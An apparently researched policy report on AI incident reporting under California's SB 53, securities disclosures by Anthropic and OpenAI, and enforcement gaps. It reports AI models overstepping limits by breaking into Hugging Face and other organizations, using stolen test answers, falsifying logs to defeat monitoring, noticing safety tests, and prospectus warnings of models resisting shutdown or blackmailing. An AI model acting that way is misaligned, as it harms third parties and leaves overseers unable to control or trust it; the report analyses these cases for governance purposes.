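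Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI then identified its models as the cause, and its announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Two of the three organizations affected by Claude had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the public might not have heard about any of these cases. OpenAI says its own security team had also spotted the activity, so it might have disclosed the incident anyway.

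A developer's silence is weak evidence that nothing happened. KQED's July article listed Meta among the companies that had not revealed a similar event, but Meta had revealed one by 10 August. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* also cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

Anthropic's search found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate applies only to one company's cybersecurity tests, in runs where the model could have reached the internet, and the search may have missed some cases. OpenAI's July post gives no comparable total from which to calculate a rate.

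Statisticians can sometimes estimate the number of hidden cases from the overlap between two independent lists, such as the incidents victims noticed and those developers found. These lists are not independent, because Anthropic started looking only after a victim had gone public.

### The incident definition, element by element

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena checked the breach against the legal definition within days of OpenAI's announcement. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), they concluded that it was unclear whether the law covered the breach. New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, but only California's law was in force.

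Three of the definition's four parts require harm that did not occur. The parts on model weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury, and nobody was killed or injured. The part on catastrophic risk covers autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, but the harm would have to exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

California would probably have received a report under an earlier draft of SB 53. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, amendments before passage added the requirement that a loss of control cause death or bodily injury. Without that requirement, a model that escaped its test environment and attacked another company would be an obvious candidate for reporting.

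That leaves the fourth part, on deception, which sets several conditions that must all be met.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the models had done this, because they had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. On another reading, the models had simply used every available means to solve the task. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The later finding that agents falsified their logs makes this condition much easier to meet, since a false log can defeat monitoring.

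The deception must also have happened "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably met this condition too, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled setting and had apparently not planned for an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that a test of whether models can get around security is designed to elicit attempts to get around the test's own security.

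The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, and only under the fourth part. If OpenAI's evaluation had led to a loss of control that injured someone, the company would have had to report it. Some press accounts described the exclusion as much broader. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local described reportable incidents as those that happen outside an evaluation. KQED also wrote that the law covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, which overlooks the fourth part.

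Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet. They argued that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious, and that an incident with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the law describes.

The case for coverage is somewhat stronger than they allow. The condition concerns risk, so the breach could meet it despite causing little actual damage. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that an unsupervised cyberattack will contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI itself called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it implied that its models' capabilities carried over to the real world. But the statute does not specify a baseline or how large an increase in risk is material.

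Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold". In the same exchange, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, listed the requirements as she understood them: computing power, spending, death or injury to 50 people, or a billion dollars. She left out the deception test, and Snow did not mention it in reply. He spoke before the outside review appeared. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it does not explain how the office applied the deception test.

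The breach's legal status is therefore better described as "unclear" than "excluded". The Claude incidents are easier to classify. They injured nobody, and Anthropic says its models got online through an open connection and mostly believed they were in a simulation. By that account, the models did not deceive Anthropic, so SB 53 almost certainly did not cover the incidents, even though they affected three organizations.

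Arnold and Llerena complain more broadly that a developer may need a full investigation to establish deception or increased risk, when an incident report is meant to start one. Other reporting laws have also had trouble with definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a federal cybersecurity law Congress passed in 2022 still has no settled definition of a reportable incident.

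Even a mandatory report might have contained less information than OpenAI's public post. On the state's form, a developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing the incident, and whether it involved internal use. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

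### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had supported only after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents. These would be cases in which a model could get past another party's security and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

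Arnold and Llerena would go further and make model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody gets hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. To limit the burden on developers, a developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller account after dealing with the incident. They would also give agencies the power to investigate and to adjust the rules as the agencies learn which incidents matter.

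The table compares how the law and the two proposals would treat four kinds of incident. The entries are interpretations that no court or agency has confirmed.

| Incident | SB 53 now | OpenAI's definition of a serious incident | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | Almost certainly not covered | Covered | Covered |
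| A model escapes its test environment but reaches no other company | Covered only if it meets the deception test | Probably not covered | Covered |
| An outsider steals model weights and nobody gets hurt | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

OpenAI's definition covers the incidents that had just embarrassed the industry but not the theft of a model, which could be more dangerous. Press accounts of OpenAI's request emphasize monitoring and security, and do not mention publishing what the monitoring finds. Any reports developers made of such incidents through the existing system would be confidential.

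Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. He also called OpenAI's statement about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved at the time. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit noted that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for restraining them.

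Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, had a different objection. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said that monitoring requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if the state eventually applied them more widely. OpenAI itself had argued a year earlier that young companies often cannot afford to comply with regulation. Kimura's concern applies more to compulsory monitoring during training than to a short incident report, which takes little work to write.

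Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. On 4 September he and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate an agreement among themselves to pace the development of more powerful models, with independent verification (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026). The agreement would not replace legislation.

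California does not appear to have amended the incident definition since then. The legislative session ended on 31 August (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, 2026), only ten days after OpenAI's request. In September Newsom signed two bills on auditing. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). As CBS News describes them, neither bill changes which incidents developers must report. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed getting the government sufficient information on serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks.

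Newsom's spokesperson responded to critics by saying that SB 53 was designed to be updated. The law requires a yearly review of only three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. These determine which companies and models the law covers, not what counts as an incident. The incident chapter lets the Office of Emergency Services recognize equivalent federal rules but does not expressly let it widen the definition of an incident, so a change would probably need a new statute.

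### Models used only inside a company

Because OpenAI never intended to release its prototype, it would not have had to publish a transparency report on it. The state might have learned about the prototype from the confidential summaries of internal-use risk assessments that developers send it. Earlier versions of SB 53 would have made more of this public, but late changes removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

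Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the confidential channel works. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's new portal had received any reports. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether any reports had come in. He also said that after the incidents, about seven months after the law took effect, the state had briefed developers on their reporting obligations.

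Employees are another possible source of information about incidents, but San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that late changes to the bill also excluded most people who work for AI companies from its protections and narrowed the safety problems they could report.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of what developers should reveal about models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data. It covers four areas:

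- capabilities, including benchmark scores and how far internal models have moved ahead of public ones;
- use, including how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- safeguards, including whether the developer has tested if a model can fool its monitors;
- governance, including who has access, which uses the company prohibits and how it responds to worrying behavior.

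Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries and send sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. For example, a developer could immediately tell a regulator how an internal model is related to its public ones, then publish the information after a short delay. They suggest reporting benchmark scores every 90 days or after a major update, whichever comes first. Their examples include procedures for handling incidents but not a count of incidents, which would have been the most useful figure in July.

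Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure has risks. Competitors could learn about a developer's research strategy, and news that it had shifted computing power to internal research might push rivals to speed up. Attackers, or a misaligned model, could use details of the safeguards to evade them. Summaries and confidential reports reduce these risks, but Charnock and colleagues concede that neither can fully protect a developer whose internal practices look bad.

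That last risk could make developers' internal assessments less candid, because a company that expects others to read them may write defensively or investigate less. Arnold and Llerena warn that this can happen even with confidential reporting. If a duty applies only when a company assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has an incentive to skip them or do them less rigorously. SB 53 has some of this weakness, because it requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use. A large developer must follow its own framework when it assesses that risk, but it decides how demanding the framework is.

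After OpenAI's disclosure, 15 states demanded more information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, whereas OpenAI says it was for internal use only. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection law. California's attorney general has also announced an investigation. These inquiries may obtain facts that the reporting law did not, but they may also lead other developers to conclude that it is safer not to look for incidents.

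But the investigations followed an actual break-in, which the victim had already made public and reported to the police. If investigators had traced the attack to OpenAI, the company could not have avoided scrutiny for long by staying silent. The objection is stronger against publishing whole internal assessments, where staff need to speculate freely about what could go wrong, than against disclosing that a model has entered someone else's systems. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum standards so that companies could not skip assessments, and would let them combine and anonymize some reports.

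### Cryptographic weaknesses disclosed to the government first

Developers sometimes have good reason to tell an agency before the public. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages, payments and passwords. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) responded by asking both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

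On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They announced no pause and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

A discovery like this is not a critical safety incident under SB 53, since it involves no injury, no catastrophe and no model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena's proposal might cover it, because it would include unexpected evidence of advanced capabilities in high-risk fields. But a state emergency office would be a poor first recipient. The people who most need the details are those who can replace the affected cryptography, and each additional reader increases the chance of a leak. California's expert report made an exception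 for specific vulnerabilities for the same reasons.

OpenAI handled the software flaw behind the Hugging Face breach in a similar way, telling the public that the flaw existed but giving the details only to the vendor. A developer can therefore disclose a problem without publishing the dangerous details. But because OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to the cryptographic findings, the public cannot check their claim that there is no immediate threat.

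The choice of agency also matters because the NSA, which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, may have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If others can find the same weaknesses, prolonged secrecy leaves people who rely on the old cryptography exposed without knowing it.

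## Safety warnings in securities filings by AI developers

A developer that sells shares to the public has to inform investors as well as state agencies and the readers of its website. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic did so in November. Meta and Alphabet, the owner of Google DeepMind, have filed with the SEC for many years.

### What changes when a developer sells shares

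Before an initial public offering (IPO), a company registers its shares with the SEC on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risk factors. The SEC comments on drafts in private before the company files publicly.

Few documents expose a company to as much liability as a prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue over a materially untrue statement, or the omission of a material fact that SEC rules required, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court contrasted section 11 with Rule 10b-5(b), under which investors cannot sue over pure silence. A developer therefore takes a greater legal risk by leaving a material safety problem out of its prospectus than out of a later annual report.

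The same act limits publicity because Congress wanted investors to rely on the prospectus. Until a company files publicly, it generally may not offer its shares, and the SEC may treat publicity that builds interest in them as an offer. After the company files, its written offers must meet the SEC's requirements, though its executives can pitch to investors in person. These limits restrict public statements more than private ones. Since 2019, the SEC has let any company sound out large institutional investors privately, even before it files.

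In June 2026, Anthropic announced in two short paragraphs that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It gave no price or number of shares, and it cited Rule 135, which lists the few facts a company may announce at that stage.

Anthropic kept publishing about safety, however. Over the next three months it disclosed its models' intrusions into three organizations and issued a long Risk Report, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI might soon be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. SEC rules allow factual information that a company regularly publishes for customers rather than investors, which probably covers most system cards. State law requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a transparency report, even if its offering is near. Anthropic's case alone doesn't show whether the company would have said more without the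 limits.

Once a developer's shares trade, it files annual reports, quarterly reports and Form 8-Ks, and Regulation FD applies to its private conversations. Anthropic's first annual report, for 2026, should be due around the end of March 2027.

For publicly listed developers, securities rules fill one gap in the state AI laws. SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of model weights if nobody is hurt. But the theft of a listed developer's best model would almost certainly be material, and the cybersecurity item of Form 8-K would require the developer to disclose it publicly within four business days of deciding that it was material. That item concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so it does not clearly cover a case like the Hugging Face breach, in which the main victim was another company.

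A private developer can tell a large investor about a worrying test result without telling anyone else, but Regulation FD generally requires a listed developer that does so to publish the result if it is material.

### Disclosure before share sales and the 2005 reform

Mark Lang and Russell Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, studied public companies that were selling more shares. These companies disclosed much more in the six months before an offering, but they did not make more forward-looking statements, which securities law discouraged. The share prices of companies that increased disclosure the most also fell further when they announced the offering. Investors may have concluded that these companies had been talking up their shares.

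In December 2005 the SEC relaxed its limits on what companies could disclose before a securities offering. Nemit Shroff, Amy Sun, Hal White and Weining Zhang (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry*, found that companies disclosed significantly more before their offerings after the reform. The additional disclosure was associated with smaller gaps in knowledge between investors and a lower cost of raising money. This suggests that the old limits had suppressed useful information as well as hype.

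Other rules changed at nearly the same time, including the 2004 expansion of Form 8-K, so the reform may not account for the whole effect. The reform gave large, established companies much more freedom than first-time issuers, whose forecasts remained restricted. A developer preparing its first offering is therefore freer to describe past test results than to predict how its future models will behave.

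### Where the Anthropic and OpenAI offerings stand

Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026. According to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026), the SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The offering totals about $81 billion, nearly all of it for the company. *Anthropic Set to Begin Trading as a $1.5 Trillion Company* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, calls it the largest IPO on record. Trading on the Nasdaq was due to start on 19 November.

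OpenAI is still private, but The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports that it is expected to seek a listing as early as 2027. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), OpenAI had planned to go public in 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it delayed the offering to address safety concerns. Falling prices for AI-related shares would also have given it a commercial reason to wait. Until it lists, OpenAI does not have to publish risk factors or file Form 8-Ks, so the public depends on the AI laws and on what the company discloses voluntarily.

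### Anthropic's warnings compared with its safety documents

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to an Associated Press count in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In SpaceX's filing, they fill 38 of more than 250 pages. Length is a poor measure of candor, because Anthropic's 93 pages also cover ordinary subjects such as keeping staff and buying computing power. Companies planning an IPO also commonly list many risks, as the IPO researcher Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

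Anthropic warns that without enough safeguards and oversight, advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies, if any, had previously told investors that their technology might cause human extinction, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Business Standard, 2026), a Reuters report on a September draft of the filing.

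Anthropic had already written about many of these dangers for the public in its system cards and Risk Reports. The table compares those disclosures with what it told investors about three subjects, using the passages of the prospectus that news organizations quoted or described.

| Subject | Warning to investors | Anthropic's safety documents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behavior | Models could "resist shutdown", engage in "blackmail" or get into other parties' systems | Catastrophic risk from misalignment rated "low" in August, up from "very low" | No rating, so readers cannot see that the risk rose |
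| Models noticing tests | "Potential" awareness is a "significant limitation" on judging safety (September draft) | Awareness is already "significant" in Mythos 5, and the model does not always mention it | Vaguer about the extent, blunter about the consequence |
| Safeguards against misuse | Anthropic would suffer if its safeguards failed | Filters against help with biological weapons were off for eleven months on some internal traffic | The failure itself |

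A model is misaligned if it acts against what its developer intended, for example by deceiving people to reach a goal. Anthropic rated the risk from such behavior "very low" in its first Risk Report, in February 2026. In April, when it assessed a new model, Mythos Preview, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. In August, it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

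Such ratings are rough, but readers can follow them over time, whereas a warning that models "could" misbehave reads the same whether the danger is rising or falling. However, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), the prospectus also cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as a real example of the unintended results of AI autonomy.

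Anthropic writes in its system card for Mythos 5, a later model, that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that analysis of its internal workings suggests it is aware that these actions are transgressive. An investor would need to read a technical document to learn this.

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's draft prospectus describes this awareness as "potential", which understates what the company had measured in Mythos 5. But the draft is plainer than the August Risk Report about why the awareness matters. In the Risk Report, Anthropic argued that it only partly undermines the company's assessments, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it significantly limits the company's ability to assess safety.

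The contrast is greatest for safeguards against misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in the August Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logs that would have flagged dangerous conversations.

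Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones with no obvious innocent explanation and a sample of the others. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about, and it retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". Investors learn very little by comparison from a warning that safeguards might fail.

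The prospectus also contains information that safety documents usually leave out. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, can cover. It said that staying at the frontier inherently involves a continuous series of new models, and that using its models in its own research could make AI progress faster than the company can evaluate and safeguard new ones. These statements describe commercial pressure on safety, which developers rarely disclose in a document that carries this much liability.

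Anthropic did not disclose in the September draft how much it spends on safety research, a figure that would have helped investors and the public. However, the company had said that month that safety research used about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July.

### Candor or self-protection

Anthropic could easily have written a blander prospectus, and a company interested only in a high share price would not have invited the reaction this one drew. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money to compete in building AI that acts more independently, while admitting that safety may not keep up. He called this a governance issue, not an ordinary technology risk.

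A cautious lawyer would have recommended much the same text, though. An investor who loses money after a disaster will find it harder to claim that Anthropic misled anyone if the prospectus warned of it. Warnings are especially useful in IPOs because the law that shields companies from many lawsuits over honest forecasts does not cover them. The warnings seem to have cost Anthropic little, since the shares sold for more than it had planned.

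Anthropic's admission of past cybersecurity incidents is consistent with both candor and legal caution. The SEC has settled cases with Altaba (formerly Yahoo!), Facebook and Pearson over filings that presented a risk as hypothetical after it had materialized, so Anthropic had a legal reason to mention its incidents regardless of how candid it wanted to be.

A company gives better evidence of candor when it publishes specific, embarrassing facts that no law forces it to disclose. By that test, Anthropic's August Risk Report is more candid than its S-1 prospectus. Mowshowitz, who read both closely, credits Anthropic with revealing a good deal in the Risk Report that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He thinks the company plays down the danger in the S-1, where he says existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice".

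The Risk Reports are not complete either. Anthropic asked one of its own models to review the August report against internal records. The model judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized the company for fully redacting an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report unchanged. Earlier, the outside evaluator METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February finding that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

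Investors have reacted more to first mentions of social issues in SEC filings than in sustainability reports, but in this case the less formal document gave the more detailed account. That could change now that Anthropic has public shareholders. Rule 10b-5 also covers Risk Reports, and a shareholder's lawsuit could quote an admission like the one about the disabled filters. If later Risk Reports describe fewer specific failures, the listing may have made SEC filings more reliable and Risk Reports less so, or Anthropic may have fixed its problems. An outside reviewer would need access to internal records to tell which.

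### Matching AI incidents to filings

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, examined whether companies' filings anticipate the harm their AI systems do. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They then compared the two in three steps:

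1. They sorted the incidents into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and disinformation.
2. They found the passages about AI in each company's risk factors and sorted these into the same types.
3. For each incident, they checked whether the company's filings covered that type of risk when the incident began, and whether its next annual or quarterly report did. They also counted cases in which the company reported the incident itself.

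The analysis excluded most incidents because they involved no company that files with the SEC. Among the remaining 1,901 incidents, companies disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident in 845 cases (44%), only afterward in 99 (5%), and only beforehand in seven. In the other 950 cases (50%), they disclosed it neither before nor after.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes, false answers and security flaws, but for only four of 169 "social system harms", which are damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings before and after the incident both disclosed that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by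 60% to 80%, and neither filing mentioned that type of risk.

Allmendinger and colleagues infer that filings record the risks companies face, not the harm other people suffer. A passenger injured by a self-driving car can sue the company, but a less informed public gives no particular person grounds to sue. The wording of the filings supports this inference, since the passages on 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety, failures and limitations named only the company as a victim.

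The result for social harms depends heavily on how finely the researchers divided the risks. They repeated the analysis with broader categories.

| What counts as disclosing the risk | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| The same one of 7 broad groups | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 26% | 20% | 33% |

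A classification with seven groups counts a warning about inaccurate chatbots as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. The researchers reasonably prefer to keep these apart, but the finding that companies omit 98% of social harms depends on that choice. The gap between social harms and system failures is more reliable because it remains at every level of grouping.

Chance also explains much of the apparent success with system failures. When the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in a given year, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for 54% of system failures, not far below the actual 62%. For social harms, the rate was 29% after shuffling, compared with an actual rate of 1%. Companies that list many AI risks will often have listed the right one by chance, so the near-absence of advance disclosure for social harms is more informative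 than the high rate for system failures.

A matched warning may be too general to be useful. In a sample of 94 matched incidents, one coder classed 43 of the matches as general. These relied on sentences such as Alphabet's statement that its AI efforts "may give rise to risks related to harmful content, inaccuracies". Tesla's warnings about crashes with Autopilot engaged were much more specific.

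Companies also seem to respond more to what other companies disclose than to their own incidents. The proportion of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, mainly because many companies started to list AI risks after the release of ChatGPT. Of the 972 times a company added a new type of AI risk, only 6% came within a year of a similar incident of its own. When a company had already disclosed the risk, it left the passage unchanged after 45% of incidents and changed it only in general terms after another 44%. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

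The study can also miss disclosures. The researchers looked only at passages that name AI or an AI technique, so a retailer that warns of warehouse injuries without mentioning its robots would appear to disclose nothing. They checked filings at two points in time, so a risk labeled "never disclosed" was absent from both but might have appeared in an earlier or much later filing. They did not look at system cards or company websites, where a developer may have described the problem in detail. The incidents also come mostly from a few famous companies because the databases rely on news coverage, and five companies account for 76% of the total.

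Claude models did most of the coding. They agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, so coding errors are a smaller worry than these gaps in coverage. The researchers also could not observe what each incident cost, so they could not tell whether a missing risk was immaterial or the company had failed to disclose something that mattered to investors.

### An AI incident item and its materiality problem

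*Governing AI through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly, Rosenblat and Moure, 2025) proposes adding an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K and a standing section on AI to companies' regular filings. The proposal draws on the SEC's cybersecurity rules, which also combine an incident item with an annual section. Those rules have led to confusion about when to use the item and to many generic annual sections.

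A securities filing item for safety incidents would put reports from every listed company into one public database, with a deadline and liability for false statements. State incident reports also have deadlines but stay confidential. A standing safety section would gather the warnings companies now scatter across their risk factors, making it easier to compare companies and years.

The SEC has so far declined to write rules specific to AI and relies on the general duty to disclose material risks. The main weakness of the proposal is that if companies had to report only AI incidents that are material to investors, they could lawfully leave out most of the harm in the incident databases. A misleading answer from Google's search engine can hurt someone without affecting Alphabet's value. Amazon and Apple had rarely disclosed the type of risk involved in the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues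 attributed to them, perhaps because each incident was tiny compared with the whole business.

The objection is weaker for a company whose whole business is frontier AI. Anthropic told investors that a significant safety incident at any frontier developer could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation that would harm its business. After that warning, it would struggle to argue that a serious incident involving its own models was immaterial. Under an item like the one Strauss and his co-authors propose, it would probably have to report an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which SB 53 did not clearly cover.

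Materiality is a less suitable disclosure test for unlikely catastrophes. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that a model will cause $20 trillion of damage and bankrupt a developer worth $1.5 trillion. Shareholders' expected loss is $150 million, or 0.01% of the company's value, while the public's is $2 billion. Investors could reasonably ignore a risk that the public would very much want to know about.

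Congress could remove the materiality test, as it did when it required mining companies to report every imminent danger order. But mine-safety inspectors had already defined those orders, and no comparable public list of AI incidents exists. If Congress borrowed the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident, securities law would have the same gaps. A very broad definition would require Alphabet to file an 8-K for every harmful chatbot answer, and readers would soon stop reading the filings.

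Allmendinger and colleagues suggest instead that public authorities impose fines large enough to matter to investors. The EU can fine very large online platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, and Britain's communications regulator can fine online services up to 10% of theirs. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small to have that effect. Anthropic took in that much roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was about $17 billion.

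While OpenAI remains private, larger fines or a new SEC disclosure item would not make it file anything with the SEC. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

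## Who checks required reports, and how far the securities comparison holds

Investors can rely on an SEC filing largely because other people check it, and some of them gain by finding a mistake. An independent accounting firm audits the annual financial statements. SEC staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years, and they later publish the questions they asked. Investors who lose money can sue. Analysts question managers. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have a reason to look for false statements.

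These checks work best on financial figures. Auditors read the rest of an annual report, including the risk factors, only for conflicts with the accounts. No auditor has verified what Anthropic told investors about the dangers of its models, so the threat of a lawsuit is the main thing keeping those warnings accurate.

| Check | Securities filing | AI safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly, of the financial statements | Illinois from 2028; California and New York require none |
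| Regulator's review | SEC staff, at least every three years | No fixed schedule in the state laws; the EU AI Office receives Model Reports before release and can test models itself |
| Lawsuits | The SEC and investors | State attorneys general; New York and Illinois bar private suits under their acts |
| Professional readers | Analysts and short sellers | Researchers, journalists and watchdog groups |
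| Employees | Protection from retaliation, and SEC rewards for useful tips | Protection for some staff in California and Illinois |

New York's office can write new rules, so it could eventually come closer to the SEC's role than California's agencies. Unlike the SEC, which oversees thousands of companies, the state agencies have only a handful of large developers to watch, so a small staff could read everything they file.

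### The enforcement record

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a developer in breach of SB 53, and no penalty under it is public. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation in February 2026. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), it concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released the week before. Sam Altman had said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project claimed OpenAI had apparently released the model without these safeguards.

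OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in its tests of this model. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

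Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

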